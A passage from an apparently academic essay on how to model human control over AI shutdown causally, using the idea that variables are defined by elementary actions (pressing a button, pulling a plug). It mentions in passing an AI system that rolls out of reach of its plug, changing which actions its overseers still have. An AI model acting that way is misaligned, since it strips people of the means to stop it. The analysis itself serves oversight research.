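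For the chatbot with a broken microphone, speaking may take less effort than finding the button. If so, the chatbot is fully disobedient when "simplest" means least effort. If "simplest" instead means involving the fewest parts of the chatbot, and the button is wired straight to the power supply, the chatbot is fully obedient.

Scientists often settle such matters by shared convention, but Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that shared conventions will always be available. A language model may now propose an experiment, a person may carry it out, and the model may then judge whether the result refutes a causal model. There is less reason to expect the person and the language model to agree on what it means to change only one thing. Jørgensen and colleagues also point out that developers can use different training methods to try to make a language model more honest, and that no common intuition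 settles whether these methods are the same intervention. An auditor who claims to have tested do(H=0) should therefore describe what they did.

### Defining variables by what people can do

The last answer starts from actions and uses them to define the causal model. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, note that asking whether an action is an intervention on X means asking whether it affects other variables only through X, which presupposes a causal model. To avoid this circularity, they take a set of elementary actions as basic and define the causal structure so that each action changes the mechanism at only one node. Causal relations then depend on the interface between a system and an outside agent who can perform these actions, and are not an internal property of the links between variables.

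For shutdown, the modeler would first list what a particular person can do, such as pressing the button, saying "stop" or pulling the plug, and then give each action its own node. The broken microphone is then immediately visible in the model. For the robot on wheels, the list includes pulling the plug only while the plug is within reach. For the committee, each reviewer can cast one vote and nobody can set the majority alone, so do(H=0) represents an action that takes at least two people.

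This approach also treats the brain-reading machine differently from how proportionality does. People can decide to stop, but they cannot choose whether the decision occurs as n1 or n2. The action is therefore deciding to stop, even if the machine responds only to n1. The machine then counts as unreliable rather than as controlled by a brain state, which seems the better verdict on human control.

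Some disputes about what counts as an intervention matter less when the question is what a person can actually do. If pressing a button stops a machine only because the press jolts a loose cable, a tester may object that the press did not act through the button's circuit, but a person standing next to the machine can still stop it. The objection matters if someone wants to press the same button remotely, which is a different action and needs its own test.

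But a list of actions also has a level of detail. A modeler can describe a press as one action or distinguish a light press from a firm one, and the rule about the stuck door applies here too. The list also depends on whose actions the modeler includes. A developer who can delete a system's weights may have full control of it when its users have none, and a user who cannot speak has a shorter list of actions than one who can.

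A list of actions also does not cover vigilance. Janzing and Garrido Mejia place the acting agent outside the system, but vigilance requires a model of what the person knows and how the AI system influences their choice. The AI system can also change which actions are available to people, as the robot does when it rolls out of reach. A modeler who lists the actions only once, before deployment, may therefore credit people with actions they can no longer perform.
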